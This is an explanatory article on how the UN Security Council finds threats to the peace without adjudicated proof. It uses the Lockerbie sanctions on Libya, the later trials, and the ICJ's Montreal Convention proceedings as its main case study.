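# Security Council determinations of a threat to the peace made without adjudicated proof

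## How the Security Council finds a threat to the peace

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty. Under Chapter VII, the Council can order every member state to stop trading with a country, and it can authorise the use of force. Before doing either, it must make a determination, which is a formal finding of aggression, a breach of the peace, or merely a threat to the peace.

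The Security Council finds a threat to the peace by a vote of its member governments. It need not wait for adjudicated proof, meaning facts that a court or tribunal has established after hearing both sides under a stated standard of proof. In 1992, for example, it imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of a Pan Am airliner, eight years before the two suspects stood trial. The arrangement is meant to let the Council act quickly. International litigation can last a decade, while an invasion, or an AI training run forbidden by some future treaty, could be over in weeks or months. But the Council may act on claims that turn out to be false, and the accused state has few means of contesting them.

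### From suspicion to sanctions

The Council's authority starts with Article 24, in which the member states confer responsibility for peace and security on the Council to ensure "prompt and effective action", and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations, set out in Articles 1 and 2. Most arguments about the legal limits of its power rely on this duty.

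If the facts are unclear, the Council may investigate under Article 34 any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to decide whether its continuation is likely to endanger peace. Article 39 does not require the Council to investigate before acting, and Article 34 does not expressly require a suspected state to let investigators in.

The Security Council makes the determination under Article 39. A threat to the peace is the broadest of the three situations in that article because it can exist before anyone has acted, whereas a breach of the peace or an act of aggression suggests that someone already has. A determination imposes no obligations by itself, but it allows the Council to make recommendations, which states may decline to follow, or to decide on enforcement measures.

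Before choosing between them, the Council may use Article 40 to call on the parties to take provisional steps to stop the situation from getting worse. These steps are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position" of anyone involved. A ceasefire is the usual example. "Call upon" sounds like a request, and lawyers have disagreed about whether such a call binds the parties. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter in a 2022 book on the law of the Council, makes a good case from the Council's practice that it can. In 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40, and in 2006 it expressly cited the article to make it mandatory for Iran to suspend nuclear work.

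The same chapter argues that a determination ought to come before any Article 40 measure, as the drafters intended. The Council has not always followed this order. It demanded ceasefires in the India–Pakistan war of 1965 and the Six-Day War of 1967 without expressly finding a threat to the peace, and its 2006 demand to Iran contained no such finding either. One can infer a determination in all three cases, or treat the two ceasefire demands as steps outside Chapter VII. The promise of neutrality is also weaker than it sounds, because almost any standstill favours somebody, as a ceasefire does by freezing the front line where it happens to be.

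Sanctions come under Article 41, which covers every measure short of armed force. Its examples include cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, but the list is not exhaustive. In 1993 the Council relied on the article to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. Article 42 covers force, which the Council may turn to when sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it does not have to try sanctions first. The drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement. Instead, the Council has authorised willing states to fight, as it did for the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Such an authorisation does not oblige any state to send soldiers.

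Sanctions reach far beyond the state they target because of two further articles. Under Article 25, all members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, including members that had no seat when the Council voted. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement, so a government that has promised the target open trade or landing rights by treaty cannot use that treaty to justify ignoring an embargo. The target cannot avoid sanctions by claiming domestic jurisdiction either, because Article 2(7), which generally keeps the United Nations out of a state's internal affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

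### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27(3), a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour out of fifteen, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". (Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven.) Only a permanent member's vote against counts as a veto. The Council has never treated an abstention as one, although the text read literally requires all five permanent members to vote yes, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. China abstained when the Council acted over Iraq's repression of its civilians in 1991 and over Libya in 1992, and both resolutions passed. Any seven members can also defeat a draft by abstaining, because it then cannot get nine votes.

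Article 27(3) also contains a narrow rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The rule does not cover decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of threatening the peace may vote on whether it is doing so and can veto the finding.

### Why the drafters left the term open

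The drafters met in San Francisco in the spring of 1945 and worked from a text that the great powers had prepared at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington the year before. Some delegations wanted definitions, but a Bolivian motion to define aggression lost by 22 votes to 12 in May, according to the United Nations Conference on International Organization's *The Search for World Peace* (1945).

The United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945) contains the explanation that the responsible committee adopted in June. The committee's rapporteur, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, wrote that progress in the technique of modern warfare made it "very difficult" to define all cases of aggression, so the Council would decide case by case. He changed the heading of that passage from "Definition of Aggression" to "Determination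 of Acts of Aggression" at the Bolivian delegate's suggestion.

Paul-Boncour was explaining why aggression was left undefined, so applying his reason to threats is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because listing every way of endangering the peace would be at least as hard as listing every way of attacking a country. In *Petulant and Contrary*, a doctoral thesis on how the permanent members use the term "threat to the peace", Paige (2017) concludes that the drafters deliberately left it undefined and that every attempt to define it at San Francisco failed.

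Other changes to the text support the same reading. The Dumbarton Oaks draft had specifically named one kind of threat, a state's failure to settle a dispute by the agreed procedures or on the terms the Council recommended. The committee deleted that paragraph and kept the general power. In the report's passage on provisional measures, Paul-Boncour replaced "According to the degree of infraction ascertained" with "As the case may be". The older wording implied that the Council would first establish how serious an offence was and then scale its response to match. The minutes give no reason for the edit, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it made the report's language less judicial.

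Most of the committee delegations that spoke on the question held that enforcement "must above all be swift", and they opposed letting the General Assembly ratify or revise the Council's decisions. They had invasions in mind, but the power they wrote applies equally to a contested accusation, where haste is more dangerous.

### Evidence without a standard

The Charter sets no standard of proof for a determination (how strong the evidence must be before the Council may accept a fact) and no burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive). The Council has no duty to give reasons. The closest provision to a hearing is Article 32, which requires the Council to invite a state that is party to a dispute before it to take part in the discussion, without a vote. Article 32 allows the state to speak but gives it no right to see the intelligence behind the accusation, to question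 whoever supplied it, or to receive an answer.

By contrast, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, requires states to prove their allegations. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, it held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". In 2003, it rejected a United States allegation that Iran was responsible for the mine that damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The United States pointed to other mines in the area whose serial numbers matched Iranian stock. The Court called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, and the allegation failed because the United States bore the burden of proof. A government with the same evidence could instead have sought a determination from the Council, which requires only nine votes and no veto.

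The Court's careful procedure takes time. Bosnia filed its claim in 1993, and the Court gave its judgment fourteen years later. The Court also cannot hear a case unless both states have consented in some form, and a state with something to hide can often withhold consent. So the Court can seldom replace the Council in an emergency.

The Council follows habits rather than rules of evidence. Paige studied 22 episodes between 1946 and 2013 in which the permanent members argued at length about whether a threat existed. In 15 of them, including every episode after 1993, the facts came at least partly from a United Nations source, such as the Secretary-General or a fact-finding mission. Members evidently trust such facts more than facts from an interested party. But Paige found no sign that United Nations fact-finding made a determination more likely.

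The members have made less use of the fact-finders' advice. Recommendations reached the Council in eight of the episodes. It followed only one without delay, the 1946 recommendation to take no enforcement action against Franco's Spain. It followed the advice on apartheid South Africa after thirteen years, and the advice on Rwanda in 1994 after four weeks, during which the mass killing of civilians continued. Paige chose contested episodes, so the Council may have followed advice more readily where its members agreed from the start. Still, independent fact-finding has mostly given the members a common set of facts to argue from, without settling the argument.

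### An act, a refusal or a risk

When the Security Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it may be claiming that a state did something in the past, such as bombing an aircraft or sending troops over a border. It may also be claiming that a state is refusing to do what the Council or an inspectorate has asked of it, or that something bad is likely to happen if the situation continues. All three claims lead to the same powers under Chapter VII, and resolutions often mix them.

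Only the Council's claims about past acts resemble verdicts. Such a claim accuses a state of a specific act, and a court could try the same question and reach the opposite answer. If the state did not commit the act, the Council was wrong when it voted. The lack of a standard of proof matters most for these claims, because the Council is deciding the kind of question a court decides without a court's procedures for establishing the facts.

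A refusal is much easier to establish. The Council or its inspectors made the request, so they can usually see whether the state has complied, and under Article 40 the Council is to "duly take account" of a failure to comply. But a government may keep inspectors out because it is hiding a weapon, because it is hiding something embarrassing and legal, or because it objects to being inspected. The Council can properly find that the refusal itself endangers peace without settling which of these is true. Governments make a mistake when they go on to treat the refusal as proof of a hidden weapon.

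The Council can find a threat to the peace without accusing anyone. In 1947 Australia proposed that the Council describe the fighting on Greece's northern frontier as a threat to the peace and call on the parties to negotiate. The Soviet Union vetoed the draft, even though it "had not cast blame", as the Australian delegate told an Assembly committee in Paris in 1948, according to the United Nations record. Some determinations that did pass also did not depend on blame. The Council has found threats in civil wars and in flows of refugees, and Paige notes that a breach of international law and a threat to the peace can each exist without the other. A finding of a threat is also a forecast, and a court has no obvious way to try a forecast. Hindsight is of limited help, because a danger that never materialised may have been imaginary, or the Council's action may have averted it.

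### Whether the discretion has limits

Scholars disagree about whether any law constrains the Council when it decides that a threat exists. The most permissive view is that in practice none does. Inger Österdahl, a Swedish lawyer quoted by Paige, wrote that the Council "may basically decide or do anything it wishes" and remain within its legal framework. In 1999 Gabriël Oosthuizen argued, as a self-described devil's advocate, that no international legal limits apply to the Council's enforcement powers.

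The more common position is that limits exist but are loose. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal took this position in 1995, when Duško Tadić challenged the Council's power to create the court that was trying him. The judges said that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but that a determination must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. Article 24 imposes the same duty, and Article 1 shows how much room it leaves. The first Purpose is to take "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace. The same sentence requires "conformity with the principles of justice and international law", but only for the peaceful settlement of disputes. It is therefore hard to show that the Council violates this text when it imposes sanctions in good faith on the basis of mistaken facts.

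Other proposed limits would constrain the Council more in extreme cases. According to *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, it is widely held that the Council may not violate *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty can set aside. Kurt Herndl argued in 1987 that the permanent members must exercise their office in good faith. De la Serna Galván (2011) reviews both limits in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)* and adds that the Council must interpret "threat to the peace" by the ordinary rules for treaties, giving the words their normal meaning in light of the treaty's purpose.

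A separate dispute concerns how general a threat may be. According to de la Serna Galván, until 2001 the Council had found threats only in particular situations in particular places. After the attacks of September 11, it declared international terrorism in general a threat in resolution 1373 and imposed duties on every state. It did much the same for weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540 in 2004. Critics such as Nicolas Angelet hold that the Council may enforce law but not make it. That objection does not apply to sanctions on one named state over one suspected activity, where the older question is whether the facts are right. None of these limits requires the Council to get them right, and it is unsettled whether a court could step in if the Council got them wrong.

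Paige examined what limits the permanent members observe in practice. She went through the transcripts of the 22 episodes, classified the reasons each member gave for or against a finding, and looked for reasons that recurred. The Council as a whole showed no consistent definition of a threat, but Paige argues that each permanent member has its own. The United States and the United Kingdom ask first whether a situation is grave enough. Russia's most frequent objection was that the proposed remedy would not work. China opposed a finding in half the episodes, most often arguing that the matter was internal to the state concerned, though it was often willing to abstain when the others agreed. France was the most willing to find a threat and the hardest to predict.

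This is useful for predicting votes, but "definition" is too strong a word for it. A reason counted as a pattern if it appeared in at least three of the relevant episodes and at least a quarter of them, so a pattern can have many exceptions. Paige writes of France that there is "no telling what they will choose to care about" on a given day. The transcripts also contain only what diplomats said in public, which may differ from their governments' reasons for voting as they did. They are better evidence of the kinds of argument that members think will persuade. The recurring arguments in Paige's conclusions concern gravity, sovereignty, human rights, the Council's mandate and the likely effect of the measures, but not how strong the evidence has to be.

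## Lockerbie: sanctions on Libya before any trial

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, 38 minutes after the plane took off from London for New York. All 259 people on board died, and the wreckage killed 11 more on the ground. In September 1989 another bomb brought down UTA Flight 772, a French airliner carrying 170 people, over the Sahara. The Security Council later dealt with the two attacks together.

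Investigators needed almost three years to name suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. On 13 November 1991 a Scottish court issued an arrest warrant for two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah, and US prosecutors brought similar charges. The Scottish prosecutors alleged that both men belonged to the Libyan intelligence services and had acted to further those services' aims, according to a later written pleading by the United Kingdom (1999) to the International Court of Justice. On 14 November Britain sent the papers to Libya and demanded that it hand over the suspects. Libya denied any knowledge of the crime and appointed its own judge to investigate the accusations.

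On 27 November the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared that Libya must surrender the accused for trial, disclose all it knew, and give access to witnesses, documents and any remaining bomb timers. Libya also had to accept responsibility for the actions of its officials and pay compensation, steps that normally follow a trial. France asked Libya to cooperate with the French magistrate investigating the UTA bombing, and joined the other two in demanding that Libya prove that it had renounced terrorism.

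### From a request to an order

The Council unanimously adopted resolution 731 on 21 January 1992. It condemned both bombings, deplored Libya's failure to respond effectively to the three governments, and urged Libya to give them a full response. The resolution contained no determination of a threat to the peace, and the word "urges" does not impose an obligation. Libya objected that the three governments were parties to a dispute and should abstain under Article 27(3), but all three voted.

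Libya then told the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, that its law did not allow it to extradite its own citizens but would not prevent the two men from surrendering voluntarily. On 3 March he reported that Libya had not complied, but that its position had evolved somewhat and the Council might wish to take this into account. Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States at the International Court of Justice the same day.

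The Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII on 31 March, ten weeks after the request and less than five months after the charges. The resolution received ten votes, one more than it needed, and five members abstained (Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe). Three of the ten votes came from the governments making the accusation, and the resolution would have failed if they had abstained.

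### What the Council called a threat

In *Resolution 748* (1992), the UN Security Council determined that the threat to the peace was Libya's failure to show "by concrete actions" that it had renounced terrorism, and above all its continued failure to give the three governments the full response that resolution 731 had urged. The Council did not determine that Libya had bombed Flight 103, and the resolution does not name either aircraft or either suspect.

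The Council based its finding on Libya's refusal to hand over Megrahi and Fhimah, which anyone could see. It could vote for sanctions without deciding who was guilty, and a later acquittal would not have made its finding false. The first part of the finding, that Libya had not shown by concrete actions that it renounced terrorism, is much harder to check. The Council did not list the actions it required, so Libya could not know when it had done enough.

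The Council's wording still implied that Libya had practised terrorism. It expected Libya to renounce terrorism and ordered it to "cease all forms of terrorist action", and a state can renounce or cease only what it has practised. Just before the determination, the Council also recalled that every state has a duty not to organise or assist terrorist acts in another state. A reader would conclude that the Council thought Libya had breached that duty.

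Libya's stronger complaint was about the demands. In resolution 748 the Council ordered Libya to comply with the paragraph of resolution 731 that dealt with the three governments' requests. Those requests included British and American demands that Libya accept responsibility and pay compensation, so the Council had apparently required Libya to pay for a crime that no court had tried. Libya replied that it was too early to discuss compensation, because that required a civil judgment, which in turn depended on a criminal one. It did offer to guarantee whatever the two suspects might owe if they could not pay.

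Part of Libya's objection that the demands presumed guilt has a reasonable answer. A state that extradites a suspect does not concede guilt, since extradition comes before the verdict, and the demand about Libyan officials might have meant only that Libya must answer for them if a court convicted them. But the demand for compensation carried no such condition, so Libya was right that it presumed guilt, even though the Council's determination of a threat to the peace did not.

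### Evidence that no defence had tested

Council members had the charges, the three governments' letters of December 1991 setting out their case, and a French communiqué stating that the judicial inquiry into the UTA bombing placed "heavy presumptions of guilt" on several Libyans. Britain had also prepared a detailed Statement of Facts and sent it to Libya. It was wary of publishing the document, and later persuaded the International Court of Justice to keep it confidential for a time, to avoid prejudicing the trial. Members with no intelligence of their own on Libya may have voted on little more than the charges and the three governments' claims.

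Judges and jurors had looked at some of this material, but only as the investigators presented it. A Scottish court issues an arrest warrant on the prosecutor's application. An American grand jury, which approves serious federal charges, normally hears only the prosecution and needs only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The French magistrate had to look for evidence on both sides, but nobody had yet argued the case before a trial court. No defence lawyer had cross-examined a witness in any of the three countries.

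The Council did not appoint a fact-finder to investigate the bombing. Boutros-Ghali's reports covered Libya's response to the requests but did not address who was responsible for the attack. The United Nations therefore had its own evidence only of Libya's refusal to comply.

### Seven years of sanctions

The sanctions took effect on 15 April 1992. States had to:

- refuse permission for any flight to or from Libya, unless a Council committee approved it on humanitarian grounds;
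- stop supplying aircraft and parts, servicing Libyan aircraft, and selling new insurance for them;
- stop supplying arms and military training, and withdraw their military advisers;
- cut the number and rank of staff at Libyan embassies, and restrict the movements of those who stayed;
- shut down the offices of Libyan Arab Airlines;
- keep out Libyans whom other states had expelled or turned away over terrorism.

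The list did not include oil, Libya's main source of income. The Council extended the sanctions somewhat in resolution 883, adopted on 11 November 1993 by eleven votes to none with four abstentions. It froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned the sale to Libya of some equipment for refining and exporting oil, but Libya could still sell oil and keep the new earnings in separate accounts.

The sanctions were harder to end than to impose. Resolution 748 set no expiry date, so they would last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had accused Libya, could each veto that decision. The Council promised to review the sanctions at least every 120 days. After reviews in August and December 1992, its president announced that the members did not agree that the conditions for changing the sanctions existed. The sanctions therefore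 stayed in place without a vote.

In resolution 883 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions if the suspects appeared before a British or American court and Libya satisfied the French judges. Libya wanted a trial in a third country and repeatedly suggested a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. The Arab League, the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) and other groups made similar proposals. In June 1998 the OAU declared that its members would stop observing the sanctions from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country.

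In August 1998 the two governments gave way and accepted a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands. On 27 August the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1192, which endorsed the trial and ordered Libya to send the suspects and any evidence the court requested. This time the Council decided in advance that the sanctions would be suspended as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the accused had arrived for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French authorities, so no member could veto the suspension. The suspension did not depend on the verdict, and it began on 5 April 1999, the day Megrahi and Fhimah reached the Netherlands.

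### What the courts found

Three Scottish judges, sitting without a jury, began hearing the case at Camp Zeist in May 2000. On 31 January 2001 they convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. They found that Megrahi had been a fairly senior Libyan intelligence officer, and inferred that the plot was of Libyan origin. These findings support what the three governments had told the Council about Libya, but the judges were trying two individuals and had no power to rule on a state's responsibility.

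The acquittal shows how much a trial can change. An important witness behind the American indictment was Abdul Majid Giaka, a Libyan intelligence employee whom the CIA had paid as an informer. At Camp Zeist the defence cross-examined him using CIA cables in which his handlers had doubted his value. The judges believed him only about how Libyan intelligence was organised and who worked there. No Council member had questioned him when the Council ordered Libya in 1992 to surrender both men, treating them alike.

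Megrahi's conviction still stands, but it has been questioned. He lost his first appeal in 2002. In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that examines possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the appeal court. Megrahi dropped that appeal in 2009, shortly before Scotland released him because he was dying of cancer. He died in 2012, still insisting he was innocent.

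His family took up the case, much of which depended on the evidence of Tony Gauci, a Maltese shopkeeper who had identified Megrahi as the buyer of the clothes that investigators found in the suitcase with the bomb. According to Khaleej Times' *Scotland court set to rule on posthumous Lockerbie bombing appeal*, the defence objected that Gauci had already seen a newspaper photograph of Megrahi as a suspect. In March 2020 the commission referred the case a second time, on the grounds that the verdict may have been unreasonable and that prosecutors had withheld evidence from the defence. Five judges rejected the appeal in January 2021.

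Together, the rulings make Libyan involvement likely but leave the case against Megrahi himself less secure than one would want for a crime of this size. France's accusation was tested less rigorously, because the Paris court that convicted six Libyans over the UTA bombing in March 1999 tried all of them in their absence.

### The letter and the money

The Council had suspended the sanctions but not lifted them, and after the verdict the United States and Britain still insisted on the other demands of November 1991. On 15 August 2003 Libya wrote to the Council that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials". It also agreed to pay up to $10 million for each Lockerbie victim, about $2.7 billion in all. The Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September in resolution 1506, by thirteen votes to none, with the United States and France abstaining.

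The letter is poor evidence that Libya carried out the bombing. Its wording closely follows the 1991 demand and does not state that any official planted a bomb or that the government ordered the bombing. Under the compensation agreement, Libya would pay $4 million per victim when the UN sanctions ended, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Even an innocent government that wanted to trade again would have had good reason to sign. In 2004 the Libyan prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, told the BBC that Libya had paid to "buy peace". His government disowned the remark the next day.

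### A third suspect

Megrahi remains the only person a court has convicted of the Lockerbie bombing. In December 2020, on the bombing's 32nd anniversary, the United States charged another Libyan, Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir al-Marimi. Prosecutors believe he was a long-serving bomb-maker for Libyan intelligence and built the device, according to The Week's *Lockerbie bombing and the long wait for justice*. They also allege that he and others acted on the orders of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. A jury will therefore hear the allegation against Gaddafi, although it can convict only Mas'ud.

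The case against Mas'ud has moved slowly since he entered US custody in December 2022. His public defenders had to go through 413,000 files, including expert evidence on explosives, fingerprints and handwriting, BBC News reported in *Trial of Libyan accused of Lockerbie bombing delayed again*. The prosecution relies partly on a confession that Mas'ud allegedly made to a Libyan officer. On 6 August 2026 the judge, Dabney Friedrich, refused to suppress it and admitted parts of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Trial Court Denies Defendant's Motion to Suppress his Statement* (2026). She also held that prosecutors could use a certified copy supplied by Scotland in 2017 in place of the original.

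Jury selection was due to start on 26 August 2026, but two days before, Friedrich postponed the trial because of new evidence. Neither side had known of the evidence until the previous Friday, as Arab News reported in *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect's trial is delayed* (2026). Prosecutors told the defence about it the next day, according to the Associated Press' *Judge postpones US trial for Libyan man charged in 1988 bombing* (2026). The court has not revealed what the evidence is, so it could help either side or matter little.

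In September Friedrich was aiming to begin jury selection on 19 January 2027, for a trial of about two months. She wanted to check that enough jurors would be available before fixing the date (Kunzelman 2026, *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man*). In October she extended the witnesses' subpoenas to the new trial date. In November the two sides were still arguing over whether the jury may see files from the Stasi, the former East German secret police, according to the filings listed in the US Department of Justice's *PanAm 103 Case Information*.

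## Whether a court could overturn the Lockerbie determination

The judges at Camp Zeist could convict or acquit two men, but they could not review the Council's finding that Libya threatened the peace. Libya took that question to the International Court of Justice, filing nearly identical cases against the United Kingdom and the United States on 3 March 1992, four weeks before the Council imposed sanctions. Both cases were pending for more than eleven years. The Court never ruled on whether the determination was valid, but its judges disagreed at length about whether it had the power to do so.

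### Libya's claim

Libya could not sue the Council, because only states can be parties before the Court. To sue Britain and the United States, it needed a treaty with both that gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes. The Montreal Convention of 1971, which deals with attacks on civil aircraft, was such a treaty. Under Article 7, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or submit his case to its own prosecutors. Article 8 makes extradition subject to the law of the requested state, and Libyan law forbade extraditing Libyans. Article 11 requires the parties to help one another with criminal proceedings.

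The International Court of Justice set out Libya's arguments in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), its order on Libya's request for urgent protection. Libya said that it had opened an inquiry into the two suspects and passed the case to its prosecuting authorities, as Article 7 required. It accused Britain of trying to force it to hand over men it was entitled to try, and of refusing to share details of the British investigation.

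The weak point in Libya's argument was that it would have been investigating its own intelligence officers, possibly for carrying out its orders. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bedjaoui* (1992), the Algerian judge Mohammed Bedjaoui admitted that a state in that position "would be judging itself". But he pointed out that the Convention covers "any person" who commits the offence, so Libya had the same choice whether or not the suspects were its agents. To take that choice away, Britain and the United States needed a rule that ranked above the Convention.

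Libya asked the Court for provisional measures, which are orders to protect the rights in dispute until judgment. It wanted the Court to forbid Britain from coercing Libya into surrendering the suspects, and to prevent any step that would prejudice Libya's rights in the case.

One of Britain's objections was that the case was premature. The Convention allows a state to go to the Court if the two sides cannot organise an arbitration within six months of a request for one, and Libya had first mentioned arbitration on 18 January. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Weeramantry* (1992), Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka accepted that Britain might be right but thought the Court could still act provisionally. Britain had dismissed the offer of arbitration as irrelevant, and one could argue that a state that refuses to arbitrate should not be able to make its opponent wait.

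### The order of 14 April 1992

The hearings closed on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted resolution 748, which turned the request for the suspects' surrender into a binding order. The Court gave both sides until 7 April to comment on the resolution. According to Bedjaoui, the United States urged the Court to refuse the measures "in order to avoid any conflict with the Security Council". Libya answered that neither body ranked above the other, and that the Council had found a threat "simply as a pretext to avoid applying the Montreal Convention".

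On 14 April, the day before the sanctions took effect, the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. Its reasoning is in paragraphs 39 to 42 of the order:

- **Paragraph 39.** Libya and Britain are both UN members, so Article 25 of the Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions. Prima facie (on a first look, which a later judgment may correct) that duty covers resolution 748. Under Article 103 it prevails over their duties under the Montreal Convention.
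- **Paragraph 40.** The Court did not yet have to decide the resolution's legal effect definitively. Whatever the position had been before the Council acted, provisional measures were no longer an appropriate way to protect the rights that Libya claimed under the Convention.
- **Paragraph 41.** The measures Libya wanted would probably impair rights that Britain appeared, prima facie, to have under the resolution.
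- **Paragraph 42.** The Court left the other questions open, including whether it had jurisdiction, and both sides remained free to argue them later.

All of this depends on the resolution being valid. If it were invalid, it would create no duty under Article 25, so there would be no Charter obligation to prevail over the Convention under Article 103. Because the resolution's validity was provisional, its priority over the Convention was provisional too.

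In the *Separate Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1992), Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, who voted with the majority, wrote that the Court had to presume at that stage that the resolution was valid, though Libya contested its validity. For him at least, the presumption decided the matter, since he wrote that without the resolution he would have thought Libya had an arguable case for interim measures.

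Bedjaoui reached nearly the same practical result by a different route. He would have held that Libya's rights deserved protection, and then that resolution 748 had "annihilated" them. He also noticed a gap in the reasoning based on Article 103, which ranks obligations under the Charter above obligations under other agreements. Libya was asserting rights, not obligations, and some of those rights came from general international law. Bedjaoui called this a "minor nuance", but it could matter more to a state that based its whole case on customary law.

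### Who could police the Council

Shahabuddeen ended his opinion by asking whether there are any limits to the Council's "powers of appreciation", meaning its power to judge for itself what a situation amounts to. He also asked who, apart from the Council, could say what any such limits are. He answered neither question, but wrote that if there are no limits and nobody to apply them, the position is "potentially curious", though not necessarily unsustainable in law.

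Shahabuddeen was more definite about how Britain had treated the facts. Britain had told the Court that a Scottish jury, not the government, would decide whether the two men were guilty. He replied that Britain as a state had already found them guilty by demanding compensation before any trial, and he worried about the effect on a jury's impartiality. But he did not suggest that this made the Council's resolution invalid.

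In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lachs* (1992), the Polish judge Manfred Lachs described the Court as the guardian of legality for the whole international community. He also held that the Council's binding decisions are part of the law that the Court must respect. The two statements are compatible if the Court may first check that a decision is binding, but Lachs did not say whether it may. He insisted only that the order was not "an abdication of the Court's powers".

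Weeramantry dissented, but he left the Council more freedom than his vote suggests. He wrote that a determination under Article 39 is "entirely within the discretion of the Council", and that it appeared no other body could judge whether a threat exists. He also insisted that the Council must stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. He came close to reconciling these views when he wrote that the Court cannot properly deal with a matter covered by a "valid" Council decision, but he did not say who decides whether a decision is valid.

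Weeramantry's disagreement with the majority was about the use of force. Resolution 748 imposed only non-military sanctions, so he thought the Court could, without contradicting the Council, order both sides to avoid any escalation that might lead to fighting. Shahabuddeen thought such an order unnecessary, because Britain had supported the resolution and so presumably would not use force unless the Council authorised it.

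Bedjaoui came closest to criticising the determination itself. He separated a legal dispute about extradition, which belonged to the Court, from a political dispute about Libya's responsibility for terrorism, which the Council could settle without a court's procedures. He observed that many people might be disconcerted to see the bombing treated as an urgent threat more than three years later. He also noted that the police had apparently hesitated for a long time between other lines of inquiry, which might have made the Council especially careful about condemning Libya.

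Even so, Bedjaoui accepted that the Court could not question the finding at that stage. He saw grounds for doubting the evidence but left the Council to weigh them. He made one exception in a footnote, writing that one might doubt a resolution's lawfulness, even at first sight, if its object or effect was to stop the Court from doing its work.

### The 1998 judgment

On 27 February 1998, almost six years after Libya filed its case, the International Court of Justice ruled on Britain's objections in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*. It found that it had jurisdiction and that Libya's claims were admissible. Britain had argued that resolutions 748 and 883 made the claims inadmissible. The Court replied that the only relevant date was 3 March 1992, when Libya filed, and that both resolutions came later.

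Britain also argued that the resolutions had since made Libya's claims moot, so that no judgment could give Libya anything. The Court left the effect of the resolutions to the merits, the final stage of the case. To accept Britain's argument earlier, it would have had to rule that Libya's rights under the Convention conflicted with the resolutions and that the resolutions prevailed, which was much of what the case was about.

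The United Kingdom read the judgment as allowing the Court to decide whether the Convention applied and whether Britain had broken it, but not to hear a separate claim that Britain had violated the Charter or Libya's sovereignty. On that reading, the validity of resolution 748 could come up only indirectly. Libya would rely on the Convention, Britain would answer that the resolution overrode it, and Libya would reply that the resolution was invalid and so could not override the Convention.

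Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American president, thought it should have stopped there. In his *Dissenting opinion of President Schwebel* (1998), written for the parallel case against the United States, he warned that the judgment might prolong Libya's defiance and show other governments how to frustrate the Council by going to court. He accepted that the Council must obey the Charter, but he called it a "monumental non sequitur" to conclude that the Court may enforce that duty, because in many legal systems a body can be bound by law without being subject to judicial review.

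Schwebel found no support for judicial review in the text of the Charter, and the Court had disclaimed such a power in 1962 and 1971. He relied even more on the drafting history. At San Francisco, Belgium proposed that a state could ask the Court whether a Council recommendation or decision infringed its essential rights. The British delegate objected that the delay would greatly help a state contemplating aggression, and Belgium withdrew the proposal. Schwebel also doubted that Stalin, who wanted the widest possible veto, would have let a court revise the Council's decisions.

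This history is less decisive than it looks. Belgium gave way after the other delegates confirmed that the recommendations it was worried about would not be binding, and that assurance does not cover binding decisions under Chapter VII. Weeramantry used the same debates to show that the Council's powers are limited, since the great powers had reassured the smaller states by pointing to the Council's duty to respect justice and international law. Schwebel had a good answer, pointing out that the drafters later deliberately confined those words to the peaceful settlement of disputes.

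The conference also rejected a second Belgian proposal, to refer UN bodies' disagreements about the Charter to the Court. But its report added that two states that disagree about the Charter may take their dispute to the Court, as with any other treaty. Although the drafters did not create a constitutional court, they did not rule out that an ordinary case between two states might raise the validity of a Council decision.

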